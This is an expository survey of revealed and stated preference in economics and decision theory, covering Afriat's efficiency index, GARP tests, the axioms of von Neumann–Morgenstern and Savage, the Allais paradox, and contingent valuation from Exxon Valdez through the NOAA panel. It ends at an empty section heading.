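Afriat's test does not allow for noise. Thurstone's inconsistent judges would soon fail a test of this kind, as would most shoppers. Afriat therefore proposed what is now called the critical cost efficiency index, which measures how badly a buyer fails.

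The index uses a stricter definition of revealed preference, in which a purchase reveals a preference over another bundle only if that bundle would have cost no more than a fraction e of what the buyer spent. Lowering e removes some of these preferences, and the index is the highest e at which the purchases satisfy GARP. The buyer of apples and pears spent £10 each week when the other week's basket would have cost £8. For any e above 0.8, each basket is still revealed strictly preferred to the other, which violates GARP. At 0.8 the preferences are only weak, which GARP allows, so her index is 0.8.

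Suppose she likes the pear-heavy basket at least as much as the apple-heavy one. Then in the second week she could have done at least as well for £8 as she did for £10. If she likes the apple-heavy basket at least as much, the same is true of the first week. So whatever her tastes, she could have saved at least 20% in one of the weeks without making herself worse off. She could not have saved more than that in either week if, for instance, she is indifferent between the two baskets and all the bundles on the kinked line that runs through them. Polisson and Quah (2024) interpret the index in general in a similar way in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*. An index of 0.9 means that for some well-behaved utility function, the consumer could have saved no more than about 10% on any purchase without being worse off, and that for every such function, she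 could have saved about 10% or more on at least one purchase.

Many applied papers describe a consumer with an index of 0.8 as wasting 20% of her income. Echenique (2022), in *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index*, objects that waste requires some goal she could have reached more cheaply, and that this goal cannot be utility because no utility function fits her choices. The index also doesn't match what she could save by rearranging her purchases. In one of his examples, scaled up here, a buyer spends £10 in each of two weeks, and the basket she buys in the other week would have cost £5 in the first week and £8 in the second. The index is 0.8 because reducing the second budget by a fifth is enough to break the cycle. But if she had swapped the two baskets, she would have spent £13 instead of £20, saving 35%.

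Polisson and Quah have a good answer to the swapping argument. A family may buy twice as much food during a festival, when prices are also twice as high. It would save money by holding the feast in an ordinary week, but it is not irrational to want the feast during the festival. Under Polisson and Quah's definition, the question is therefore whether a consumer could have reached the same utility for less money on the same occasion. Echenique accepts this account of the index and recommends that applied papers adopt its wording. He objects here to the looser talk of waste.

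He also argues that the index is a poor way to rank people by how rational they are. In his example, Alice and Bob each have two sets of tastes. Alice follows one set in nine periods out of ten and the other in the tenth, while Bob alternates. Alice is more consistent, but at the prices Echenique chooses, both score 0.8. The index depends on how far the budgets must shrink to remove every cycle, so Bob's repeated reversals need not lower his score. In another example, the person whose tastes vary more gets the higher score. Polisson and Quah's interpretation does not solve this problem, because a precise measure of cost inefficiency may still be a poor measure of how stable someone's preferences are.

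### Tests on real buyers, and what counts as a pass

In *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011) examined about two years of supermarket food purchases by 494 American households. About four in five violated GARP. To measure the severity of the violations, they calculated how much a trader could make by exploiting each cycle, as the dealer did with the stamp collector. The amount was roughly 6% of spending, which is fairly small. Food is only part of what a household buys, so a household that appears inconsistent over food might be consistent over all its purchases if something missing from the supermarket's records changed in the meantime.

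Experimenters can avoid that problem by setting the budgets themselves. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues asked about 1,200 adults from a Dutch household panel to make 25 decisions each. In each decision, participants divided a budget between two accounts, at an exchange rate that varied from one decision to the next. They knew that only one account, chosen with equal probability, would pay out. The average efficiency index was about 0.88, and participants who scored one standard deviation higher had 15% to 19% more household wealth on average. Careful choice may help people accumulate wealth, but this correlation cannot establish that. Choi, Kariv and colleagues also used the scores to compare people's rationality, which is the use that Echenique disputes. Others have since run similar tests on language models.

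A good score is informative only if the budgets make violations possible. Suppose a buyer's spending doubles while prices stay the same. She can now afford last year's basket, but last year she could not have afforded this year's. She cannot violate GARP whatever she buys, so her index will be a perfect 1. The test has no statistical power, meaning no chance of detecting inconsistency if it is there. This is a particular concern with national statistics, because spending tends to grow faster than relative prices change. Echenique mentions a 1981 paper in which Steven Landsburg used revealed preference to argue that British consumers' tastes were stable from 1900 to 1955. For some pairs of those years, the purchases probably could not have contradicted each other whatever people's tastes were.

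A test may be easy to pass even when the budgets cross. In the example of two weeks of apples and pears, a buyer with no preferences might spend her £10 at a random point along each week's budget line. In each week, there is a one in three chance that her basket would have been affordable in the other week. She violates GARP only if this happens in both weeks, which has a probability of one in nine, so she passes eight times out of nine. With 25 budgets, there are 300 pairs of choices that could violate GARP, as well as longer cycles, so passing is much harder. Researchers often simulate random buyers on the same budgets and check whether real people score higher, since a score of 0.88 would be unimpressive if random choice produced 0.85.

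Isaac notes that a cycle in a buyer's choices may still take a very large number of observations to find if she satisfies the weak axiom but violates the strong one. Habits also make consistency hard to test. If what a buyer enjoys next year depends on what she consumes this year, she will, if rational, choose a plan for her whole life. All her purchases then amount to one choice from one budget, and one choice is not enough to reveal an inconsistency.

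### What consistent purchases leave open

Suppose another buyer takes four kilos of apples and three of pears at the first week's prices, and three kilos of apples and four of pears at the second week's. She spends £10 each time, and the other basket would have cost £11, so she passes the test. Afriat's inequalities hold if we give both baskets a utility of zero and set both λs to 1. They also hold if we then raise either basket's utility to a half, so we can't tell from her purchases which basket she prefers. More purchases at other prices would narrow the possible rankings, but the theorem guarantees only that at least one utility function fits, and many usually do.

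Economists may want to judge from what people have bought whether an allocation of goods is Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can gain without someone else losing. The answer depends on people's preferences. In *Empirical welfare economics*, Chambers and Echenique (2025) work out when an allocation is Pareto optimal for at least one set of utilities consistent with people's past choices. The same allocation might be inefficient under other utilities that fit those choices equally well.

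The theorem also leaves open what caused the purchases. Hands notes that critics have described this problem as a dilemma. If revealed preference is only consistency among purchases, it describes a pattern without explaining it. If preferences produce the purchases, the theory again relies on something unobserved, which Samuelson set out to avoid in 1938. Amartya Sen made a related criticism from 1973 onward. A buyer might pass GARP because she weighs every option, or because she habitually spends a fixed share of her money on each good. This habit always produces consistent purchases, as maximizing a standard utility function would, even if she has never compared two baskets.

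Passing GARP also doesn't mean that a consumer is choosing what is good for her. A smoker who wants to quit can satisfy the axiom by buying cigarettes consistently, while the buyer who bought extra pears for a guest violates it even though her choices may have been good for her.

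## Preferences over gambles in decision theory, 1944 to 1965

The buyers in consumer theory know what they are getting. Decision theorists studied how a person ranks gambles, whose outcomes she does not know in advance. They hoped to work out from that ranking how much she wants each outcome and how likely she thinks it is.

### Ramsey's bets

The philosopher Frank Ramsey sketched the method in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He wanted to use a person's willingness to bet on something to measure how strongly she believes it. Because her bets also depend on how much she wants the prizes, he needed a way to separate the strength of her belief from the strength of her desire.

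He started with a proposition that she does not care about for its own sake, such as that a coin has landed heads. He called such a proposition ethically neutral. Suppose she prefers a week in Rome to a week in Oslo, but is indifferent between "Rome if heads, Oslo if tails" and "Oslo if heads, Rome if tails". She must then think heads and tails equally likely, so he can use the coin to measure her desires. If she is indifferent between a week in Paris and a toss for Rome or Oslo, Paris lies halfway between them. If Oslo has a utility of 0 and Rome a utility of 1, Paris has a utility of 0.5. If she is indifferent between Vienna and a toss for Rome or Paris, Vienna has a utility of 0.75.

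These utilities can measure her other beliefs. Suppose she is indifferent between Vienna and a bet that sends her to Rome if the government wins the next election and to Oslo if it loses. She then gives the government a 75% chance of winning, provided that the election result would not affect how much she enjoyed either city.

Ramsey never gave a full proof that the method works. Elliott (2017), in *Ramsey Without Ethical Neutrality*, calls Ramsey's system "somewhat incomplete" and offers a theorem that does not use ethically neutral propositions.

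### The standard gamble

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern considered an easier case, in which the person already knows the probabilities. Their approach leads to a procedure now called the standard gamble.

Take the smoker who ranks quitting above cutting down to five cigarettes a day, and cutting down above staying at twenty. A researcher asks her to compare a certain cut to five with a treatment that will make her quit with probability p and otherwise leave her at twenty. She prefers the treatment when p is close to 1 and the certain cut when p is close to 0. Suppose she is indifferent at 70%. If quitting has a utility of 1 and staying at twenty a utility of 0, then

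u(five a day) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7

So cutting down takes her seven tenths of the way from her worst outcome to her best.

This calculation assumes that a gamble is worth the average utility of its outcomes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed that the assumption follows from conditions on her preferences. Her ranking of gambles must be complete and transitive, and must satisfy two further axioms, given here in the form used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*:

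- Continuity: if A ≽ B ≽ C, there is some probability p at which she is indifferent between B and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise.
- Independence: if A ≽ B, then a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives B with probability p and C otherwise, whatever C and p are.

Suppose the smoker is also indifferent between ten cigarettes a day and a 40% chance of quitting, and she faces an even chance of smoking five or ten a day. By independence, we can replace each outcome with the gamble she finds equally good. The result is a gamble over two gambles, and the theory assumes that she cares only about the overall probabilities. Her overall chance of quitting is 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.55, and otherwise she stays at twenty. We can reduce any gamble over these outcomes to a single chance of quitting in this way, and she prefers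 a larger chance to a smaller one. That chance is the gamble's average, or expected, utility.

A person's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if the person ranks all gambles by the expected value of some utility function. That function is unique except for its zero point and unit.

The continuity axiom can seem unreasonable, because many people say they would not accept any risk of death for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 note, despite the small risk of being hit by a car.

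The resulting number doesn't show whether one person gains as much as another. Another smoker may also be indifferent at 70% but gain less from cutting down, because twenty a day may be torture to one of them and a mild nuisance to the other. The number also reflects any dislike of risk. A smoker who feels that five a day is exactly halfway between twenty and none, but who hates gambling, might still want a 70% chance of quitting before accepting the gamble.

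### A price with consequences

Finding the point of indifference can take many questions, and people have little reason to answer a hypothetical question carefully. In 1964 Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak proposed a procedure that needs only one answer per item and gives that answer real consequences. They asked people for the lowest price at which they would sell a gamble. Experimenters also use a version in which people buy ordinary goods.

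Suppose a woman values a mug at £6. She writes down a bid, and the experimenter draws a price at random. She buys the mug at that price only if it is no higher than her bid. If she bids £8 and the price is £7, she pays £7 for something worth £6 to her. If she bids £4 and the price is £5, she misses the chance to buy the mug for less than it is worth to her. Her bid affects whether she buys but not what she pays, so her best bid is £6. Economists call a procedure incentive compatible when a truthful answer is the respondent's best answer.

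A small error costs her little, however. If every price from £0 to £10 is equally likely, a truthful bid earns her £1.80 on average, because she buys 60% of the time at an average gain of £3. A bid of £7, which is £1 too high, earns £1.75, only 5p less, and a bid of £8 earns £1.60.

When the item is itself a gamble, the random price makes the whole procedure a gamble on a gamble, and truthful answers may not be best for someone who violates the independence axiom. Psychologists also found that people often put a higher price on one of two gambles but choose the other when offered both.

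### Savage's theorem

Most decisions do not come with known probabilities. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, Savage (1972) gives the example of a cook making an omelette, with five good eggs already broken into a bowl and a sixth egg that may be rotten. Breaking the sixth egg into the bowl gives him a six-egg omelette if it is good and no omelette if it is rotten. If he breaks it into a saucer first, he will have an omelette either way, but also a saucer to wash. Savage called the condition of the egg the state of the world, and what happens to the cook the consequence. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state.

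Savage's best-known axiom is the sure-thing principle. In his example, a businessman would buy a property if he knew the Republicans would win the next election, and would also buy it if he knew the Democrats would. Savage concludes that the businessman should buy it even without knowing who will win. In the formal version, a person choosing between two acts can ignore any state in which both have the same consequence.

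Savage also assumed that the person's ranking of acts is complete and transitive, and that she strictly prefers at least one act to another. Her ranking of consequences must be the same in every state, and which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. Finally, he assumed that the possible states can be divided so finely that changing an act's consequence in any one part, even to something terrible, would not reverse a strict preference.

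To see how preferences between bets yield probabilities, suppose a woman would rather win £10 if it rains tomorrow than win £10 if a coin lands heads. She must think rain more likely than heads. We can measure her belief more precisely with three coin tosses, which have eight equally likely results. If she would rather bet on rain than on any four of these results, but would rather bet on any five than on rain, her probability of rain lies between 4/8 and 5/8. More tosses would narrow the range.

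Savage proved that a person whose preferences satisfy all his axioms ranks acts by expected utility, and that her preferences determine the probabilities uniquely and the utilities up to the choice of zero point and unit. Von Neumann and Morgenstern had taken the probabilities as given.

### Preferences among things nobody can choose

Savage wanted preference to be "determined, at least in principle, by decisions between acts", and he objected to settling it by introspection. By that standard, preferences over gambles are revealed rather than stated. But his theorem requires a ranking of every possible function from states to consequences, including many that nobody could offer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of an act that leads to a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains.

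Describing consequences more precisely makes this worse. Lemonade is better on a hot day than on a cold one, so for its value not to depend on the state, the consequence has to be "lemonade in hot weather". The theorem then requires the person to rank an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather when the weather is cold. Her ranking can come only from her answer to a strange question about that act or from the theorist's assumption. Later work reduces the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* reports that Gaifman and Liu (2018) obtained essentially the same result while assuming only two acts that each have the same consequence in every state.

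In 1965 the philosopher Richard Jeffrey dropped the requirement that a person could choose what she ranks. In *The Logic of Decision*, the objects of preference are propositions, and one section concerns "Preference between News Items". A woman may prefer the news that it will be sunny on Saturday to the news that it will rain, though she cannot choose the weather. The holder of a lottery ticket likewise prefers winning to losing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a real preference. Acts are simply propositions that a person can make true. Jeffrey's formula for the desirability of a proposition p is

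Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) · P(pᵢ | p)

where the pᵢ are the different ways in which p could be true, and P(pᵢ | p) is the probability of each if p is true.

A woman who enjoys smoking is deciding whether to quit. She would rather smoke whether she is going to live a long time or die young. The sure-thing principle can't be used to conclude from this that she should smoke, because smoking affects how long she is likely to live. Suppose smoking adds 1 to the value of her life and a long life adds 10, and she thinks she has a 50% chance of a long life if she smokes and 80% if she quits. Jeffrey's formula gives smoking a score of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × 1 = 6 and quitting a score of 0.8 × 10 = 8.

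Savage's theory can handle her decision if the states describe how her body reacts to smoke, because smoking does not change that. But an analyst then has to know which states she believes her choice does not affect, and the theory was supposed to derive her beliefs from her preferences.

Jeffrey's approach also has a drawback. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved a representation theorem for it in the 1960s, but the probabilities are not unique. Two sets of probabilities can fit the same preferences and still differ on which of two propositions is more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this may be why economists have largely ignored the theory. The philosopher James Joyce accepts the result because he sees no reason for preferences alone to determine a person's beliefs. He shows that adding conditions directly on beliefs can restore uniqueness.

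### Belief multiplied by utility

Savage's own uniqueness result also depends on an assumption that choices cannot test. Suppose a woman decides each morning whether to carry an umbrella, and two observers explain the same choices differently. One thinks she gives rain a probability of 0.5 and cares equally about what happens to her on wet and dry days. The other thinks she gives rain a probability of 0.25 but cares three times as much about what happens to her on wet days.

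Take any act, and let w be its utility if it rains and d its utility if it stays dry, as the first observer measures them. The two observers calculate its expected utility as follows:

First observer: 0.5w + 0.5d

Second observer: 0.25 × 3w + 0.75d = 0.75w + 0.75d

The second figure is always one and a half times the first, so both observers rank all acts in the same order and predict the same choices. In general, her choices depend only on the product of a state's probability and the utility of the outcome in that state, so we can raise one and lower the other in proportion without changing her choices.

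Savage's axioms do not help, because both observers attribute the same preferences to her. He required her to rank consequences in the same order in every state, but the gaps between them can still differ in size from state to state. His probabilities are unique only if we also assume that each consequence has the same utility in every state. Asking her how likely she thinks rain is might separate the two explanations. Philosophers later argued more broadly that a choice shows what someone prefers only if we know what she believes.

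Choices can still rule some explanations out. Andrews points out in *Revealed Rationality* (2026) that Savage's axioms apply to a ranking of all acts, which no finite set of data contains. Echenique and Saito (2015) gave a test of whether a list of purchases is consistent with Savage's theory, as Afriat had done for consumer theory. Their test applies to purchases of claims that each pay out in one state, and it assumes that an extra pound never becomes worth more to a person as she gets richer.

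Suppose an experimenter gives a woman tokens to spend on rain tickets, which pay £1 if it rains, and dry tickets, which pay £1 if it does not:

| Round | Tokens | Price of a rain ticket | Price of a dry ticket | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 1 | 5 rain, 2 dry |
| 2 | 21 | 1 | 1 | 10 rain, 11 dry |

Her purchases satisfy GARP, since she could not have afforded the second set of tickets in the first round. But in the first round rain tickets cost twice as much as dry tickets and she still bought more of them, so she must think rain at least twice as likely as dry weather. In the second round the prices were equal and she bought more dry tickets, so she must think dry weather at least as likely as rain. No single set of probabilities fits both rounds, so unchanged beliefs cannot explain her purchases.

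But she may have needed the first £5 for a taxi on a wet day. If money is worth more to her when it rains, at least up to that amount, even odds can explain both purchases. Andrews notes that Echenique and Saito also have a version of the test that allows for this.

### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais challenged the axioms with two pairs of gambles. They are easiest to compare as a lottery with 100 tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

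| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer A to B, because A makes them rich for certain, and D to C, because both are unlikely to win and D's prize is much bigger. But A and B pay the same as each other on tickets 12 to 100, and so do C and D. On tickets 1 to 11, A is identical to C and B is identical to D. Independence and the sure-thing principle therefore require anyone who prefers A to B to prefer C to D.

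No utility function can fit the usual answers. Let winning nothing have a utility of 0, 500 million a utility of 1, and 100 million a utility of x. Preferring A to B requires x > 0.10 + 0.89x, so x must be greater than 10/11 (about 0.91), but preferring D to C requires 0.10 > 0.11x, so x must be less than 10/11.

On one reading, these people make a mistake. Savage gave the usual answers when Allais put the gambles to him, but after laying them out by ticket, as above, he decided that his preference for D had been an error. He describes a similar experience with cyclic preferences. When he looks at the three preferences side by side, he is persuaded that at least one of them is not a preference "any more". But he admits that he could not really refute someone who said that the axioms went against their own taste.

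On the other reading, the axioms misdescribe what people value. Winning nothing with B means having turned down a certain fortune, which may be much worse than winning nothing with D. If we count these as different outcomes, the usual answers no longer violate independence. But Savage's theorem would then require people to rank acts in which they regret turning down a certain fortune that nobody had offered them. And if we can redescribe outcomes whenever someone violates an axiom, no choice could count against it. A bolder way to defend the usual answers is to accept that they violate independence and argue that certainty is worth something in itself, so that it is reasonable to judge a gamble as a whole. *On rereading Savage* (2021) uses the example more modestly, to show what the axioms imply.

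It would help to know whether people keep their answers after someone shows them the table and explains the conflict.

### Predicting choices and correcting them

How much Allais's choices matter depends on what the theorem is for. Savage distinguished an empirical use of his axioms, to predict what people or animals will do, from a normative use, as a test of consistency like logic. He called the empirical theory "crude and shallow" and mainly wanted to use the axioms to police his own decisions. Ramsey had moved in the same direction in his 1929 note *Probability and Partial Belief*, which replaced his earlier psychological reading of probability with one based on consistency.

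The usual answers to Allais's choice problems contradict expected utility theory as a description of how people choose. Someone who uses the theory as a standard for how people should choose can reply that the answers may show only that people often fall short of it, as they do in arithmetic. That reply is weaker if people understand that their choices conflict with the theory and still stand by them.

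A person who satisfies every axiom need not calculate expected utilities. The theorems show that her preferences can be represented as if she did. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows other readings, but holds that the best explanation of such preferences is that the numbers in this representation reflect her actual beliefs and desires.

Using the axioms to measure utility requires more than using them as norms, because measurement works only if people's answers roughly follow the axioms. For people who give the usual answers, the result depends on which gambles the researcher offers. Their choice between A and B implies a utility above 0.91 for 100 million francs, while their choice between C and D implies one below 0.91.

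## Stated preference surveys and their comparison with real choices, since 1947

Economists who studied markets mostly distrusted hypothetical questions, although decision theorists were willing to consider preferences between gambles that nobody could offer. But some of what economists wanted to value cannot be inferred from what people buy. When a family drives to a beach, an economist can use the time and petrol they spend to estimate what the trip is worth to them. Someone who would pay something to keep oil off a remote coast she will never visit does nothing that an economist could observe. Economists call the value she places on the coast its passive use value. Carson (2012) argues in *Contingent Valuation* that leaving such values out of a comparison of costs and benefits amounts to setting them at zero. Economists can instead estimate them by asking people what they would pay.

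### Hats, shoes and overcoats

Thurstone had tried asking in 1930, at the suggestion of the economist Henry Schultz, and published the results a year later. Moscati describes the experiment in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory* (2004). Thurstone wanted to draw one woman's indifference curves. He started from a bundle such as eight hats and eight pairs of shoes, asked her to compare it with a long series of other combinations, and drew a curve that separated, as far as possible, the combinations she preferred from those she liked less. He assumed that satisfaction grows with the logarithm of quantity, so each curve joins bundles with the same value of

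k₁ log x₁ + k₂ log x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the quantities of the two goods and k₁ and k₂ are the weights she gives them. This assumption gave him a test. Her comparisons of hats with shoes showed the relative weight of those two goods, and her comparisons of hats with overcoats did the same for that pair. Together they implied a relative weight for shoes and overcoats. When he asked her to compare shoes with overcoats directly, her answers fitted the prediction quite well.

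The subject of Thurstone's experiment never received any hats. When he presented the experiment to economists in 1932, Mordecai Ezekiel objected that people's answers can differ from their behaviour. W. Allen Wallis and Milton Friedman made the same objection in 1942, insisting on "actual reactions to actual stimuli". They also doubted that an experiment with real goods would work. In their example, a child who had to eat whatever mixture of sweets and ice cream she chose would need to face the same offers day after day, and her tastes would change before the experimenter had enough choices to draw an indifference curve. By their own argument, hypothetical questions have the advantage that people can answer many of them before their tastes change.

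In 1947 the economist S. V. Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed asking people to value things that are not sold in any market. Robert Davis carried out the first known survey of this kind in 1963, on recreation areas in Maine. Johnston, Boyle and colleagues (2017), in *Contemporary Guidance for Stated Preference Studies*, quote the reply many economists would have given at the time: "Ask a hypothetical question and you will get a hypothetical response."

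Richard Bishop and Thomas Heberlein tested that reply in 1979 by offering some hunters real money for their goose-hunting permits and asking others hypothetical questions. The amount hunters said they would pay for a permit was close to an estimate based on their travel costs, and economists have often cited the study in support of surveys. But hunters' hypothetical selling prices were about 60% higher than the real ones.

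### Contingent valuation and the Exxon Valdez

In a contingent valuation survey, researchers describe a change, such as a cleaner river, and ask questions to find out what people would pay for it. The method gets its name because the answers are contingent on the scenario. The best-known example came after the tanker Exxon Valdez hit a reef in March 1989 and spilled 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound in Alaska. The state of Alaska funded a survey to estimate what the American public had lost, and Carson, Mitchell and colleagues explain how they carried it out in *Contingent Valuation and Lost Passive Use* (2003).

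The team first spent 18 months developing a scenario that people would understand and believe, using focus groups, trial interviews and four pilot surveys. Interviewers showed maps and photographs of the Sound. They said that the oil had killed between 75,000 and 150,000 birds, but that it threatened no species with extinction and bird numbers would recover within three to five years. They then described a plan to prevent a second spill, in which two Coast Guard ships would escort every tanker through the Sound for ten years. When the team could not choose between two designs on other grounds, they took the one that would produce lower values. For example, they showed no photographs of oiled birds.

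The researchers also had to choose how people would pay, known as the payment vehicle. They considered higher oil prices, but Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and petrol prices were unstable, so answers might have reflected worries about petrol. They chose a one-off federal tax instead, partly because people find it harder to ignore their budgets when faced with a single payment than with a series of small ones.

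The interviewers asked how each respondent would vote if the plan cost her household a particular amount. The team had randomly assigned each home one of four amounts. Asking for the most she would pay would have been simpler, but people rarely have to put a price on a coast. Before asking for her vote, the interviewers read out reasons other people had given for voting against the plan, so that she would feel free to do the same. The team approached a random sample of about 1,600 homes across the country, and 75% of eligible households took part.

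| Tax per household | For | Against | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 | 67% | 30% | 3% |
| $30 | 52% | 39% | 9% |
| $60 | 51% | 44% | 6% |
| $120 | 34% | 59% | 7% |

Carson and colleagues estimated the most people would pay from how support fell as the tax rose, because nobody in the survey named a maximum. Every respondent also answered a follow-up question, with a higher amount if she had voted for the plan and a lower one if she had not. If she voted for the plan at $30 and against it at $60, it was worth between $30 and $60 to her. They counted "not sure" as a vote against. They estimated that 29% of people would pay less than $5 and 9% would pay more than $250.

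If we value everyone at the bottom of their range, the mean is $53.60. The 9% at the top contribute $22 of this, even though we count each of them at exactly $250. When the researchers fitted a smooth curve to the answers, they got a median of $30 and a mean of $97. Allowing for a group who would pay nothing reduced the mean to $79. The mean therefore depends heavily on how much the keenest people would pay, which the survey could not show because it included no amount above $250.

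Carson puts the national total at about $3 billion. Multiplying the median of $30 by roughly 100 million American households gives that total, but using the mean of $97 would give almost $10 billion. The median is the highest tax that half the public would vote for, while the mean is the natural figure for adding up everyone's loss. The choice between them affects the total much more than sampling error does, since the 95% confidence interval for the median was only $26 to $35.

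Both totals are far larger than the loss economists could infer from behaviour. Jerry Hausman, Daniel McFadden and a colleague estimated the value of lost recreation in the Sound at about $4 million. Exxon settled for about $3 billion after seeing the survey results, and spent about two thirds of that on responding to the spill and restoring the area. Both sides wanted to avoid a long trial and no court ruled on the method, so the settlement's match with the survey's total does not confirm the estimate.

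### Diamond, Hausman and the NOAA panel

Exxon had funded its own research, and its consultants concluded that contingent valuation was unreliable. Their papers appeared in Hausman's *Contingent Valuation: A Critical Assessment* (1993). Carson, on the other side, had led the economic part of the government's damage assessment, so researchers on both sides had worked for a party to the dispute.

Peter Diamond and Jerry Hausman argued that people answer these surveys as they give to charity. Most people give nothing to most charities, but give $10 or $20 to the few they support. Answers to open questions about the environment similarly include many zeros and a number of sizeable sums. Diamond and Hausman inferred that respondents were expressing approval and enjoying the "warm glow" of giving, so their answers did not measure what the particular programme was worth to them. They and two colleagues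 also reanalysed a survey about strawberries, which people can buy. Respondents had overstated how many they would buy at each price, by as much as 50%.

The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which was writing the federal rules on damages from oil spills, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to assess the method. Arrow, Solow and colleagues (1993), in *Report of the NOAA Panel on Contingent Valuation*, found several of the criticisms compelling. An average household might say it would pay $50 to prevent one oil spill, but paying even $5 to prevent each of the many possible spills, polluted rivers and hazy views could take up a large part of its income.

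Arrow and colleagues also considered experiments with real payments. In Norway, people said they would pay significantly more to join an environmental organisation than they paid when they had the chance. In Montana, researchers asked one group whether they would give money to maintain the flow of two rivers where rare fish spawn, and asked another group to actually give it. More people agreed when the gift was hypothetical, but those who agreed in each group named or gave similar amounts, so people mostly exaggerated whether they would give at all.

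The panel recommended making the survey resemble a referendum. Voters sometimes decide whether to tax themselves for a school or a park, and we treat the result as evidence of what they want. An open question about the most a respondent would pay lets her make a point by naming a large sum she won't have to pay. A vote on a fixed tax gives her no strategic reason to lie, though she may still want to please the interviewer, or vote against a good plan because she thinks the oil company should pay. Arrow and colleagues also called for random sampling, careful pretesting and, preferably, interviews in person. They concluded that a well-run survey could be "reliable enough to be the starting point of a judicial process of damage assessment".

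### The saved birds

Arrow and colleagues were most troubled by surveys in which people would pay about the same for very different amounts of a good. William Desvousges and colleagues had asked shoppers in a mall what they would pay to stop migratory birds from dying in oil-filled ponds. Some read that the measure would save 2,000 birds, others 20,000 and others 200,000. On average, all three groups would pay about the same. People may value each additional bird less as the number grows, but Arrow and colleagues found it hard to explain why they would pay a fair sum to save the first 2,000 birds and nothing more to save the next 198,000. We would expect this result if people were paying for the warm glow of giving.

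But the shoppers also read what proportion of all the birds would die: "much less than 1%" for 2,000 birds, less than 1% for 20,000 and about 2% for 200,000. The largest programme does a hundred times as much good as the smallest if a shopper cares about each bird, but none of the programmes makes much difference if she cares about whether the species thrives. The study could not separate these explanations. Michael Hanemann later repeated it with deaths of 1% and 10% of the population, and people would pay considerably more to prevent the larger loss.

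The panel recommended that any survey for use in court include a scope test, in which researchers ask separate groups about a smaller and a larger version of the same good. Carson found 30 such tests in which respondents said they would pay significantly more for the larger version. They said they would pay almost twice as much in two large surveys, one about pesticide deposits off Los Angeles and the other about a conservation zone in Australia. These results refute the claim that such surveys can never detect differences in scope, but they don't show how often surveys fail the test, because Carson does not say how many tests he would have counted as failures.

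Passing also does not show that the values rise by the right amount. Carson gives several reasons why we cannot say what the right amount is. Further improvements may be worth less than the first, people may doubt that the government could deliver a very large programme, and someone may want a few more wolves but not many more. These points are reasonable, but they make it hard to say which answers would count against the method.

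Some critics therefore want a stricter test. If researchers divide a programme into two parts, the value people place on one part, plus the value they place on the other once they have the first, should equal the value they place on the whole. Ian Bateman and colleagues ran this test in 1997 with students and two familiar goods, coffee and pizza, and the values did not add up. Carson concludes that it is unfair to hold surveys to a standard that choices of ordinary goods do not meet. That answers the charge that surveys are especially bad, but both surveys and ordinary choices still conflict with consumer theory.

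### When a truthful answer is the best answer

In 1954 Samuelson predicted that people who filled in questionnaires about a public good would understate how much they wanted it, hoping others would pay. The critics of contingent valuation expected respondents to exaggerate. Carson and Theodore Groves argued in 2007 that respondents can do either, depending on what effect they think their answers will have.

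Suppose an escort-ship plan is worth v to a woman and would cost her c in tax. She thinks that the government may take notice of the survey, so that a yes from her would raise the plan's chance of going ahead by a small amount ε. Compared with a no, a yes is worth

ε(v − c)

to her. This is positive if the plan is worth more to her than the tax and negative if it is worth less, so the truthful answer is best however small ε is. If ε is zero, she has nothing to gain or lose by any answer, and economic theory cannot predict what she will say. The same is true if she doesn't care whether the plan goes ahead. Economists call a question consequential when a respondent thinks that her answer might affect an outcome she cares about and that she would have to pay if the plan went ahead.

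Carson and Groves give further conditions for a truthful answer to be the respondent's best choice. The government must be able to make her pay if the plan goes ahead, whichever way she voted, and her answer must not affect what it offers her later. If she thought that voting no might lead to a cheaper plan next year, she could have a reason to reject a plan that was worth the tax to her.

Suppose a charity asks whether she would contribute to the plan. A yes may encourage it to launch an appeal, but does not oblige her to give anything. The cost c drops out, and a yes is worth roughly εv. So anyone who wants the plan should say yes and then leave the giving to others. The Norwegian and Montana experiments both involved voluntary payments, and Carson thinks the real puzzle is why the gaps in such studies are not larger. By the same reasoning, people in market research should say yes to a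 new product, because they can decide whether to buy it once it is on sale. They should seem reluctant to buy an existing product, because that may bring the price down.

Carson also uses this argument to explain why different question formats produce different values. Many psychologists take such differences as a sign that people construct their preferences while answering. Carson replies that each format gives people different incentives, so even respondents with settled preferences should answer differently. Even in the Exxon Valdez survey, the first vote was incentive compatible but the follow-up question generally was not, and Carson and colleagues accepted that using the follow-up would probably lower their estimate.

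Whether a survey is consequential depends on what the respondent believes, and researchers can find that out only by asking her. In a national survey ε is also tiny, so she loses almost nothing by answering carelessly, just as a slightly wrong bid for a mug costs a buyer only a few pence. Good incentives also give her a reason to report her value truthfully, but they don't give her a value if she has never thought about what the coast is worth to her.

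### How far answers match behaviour

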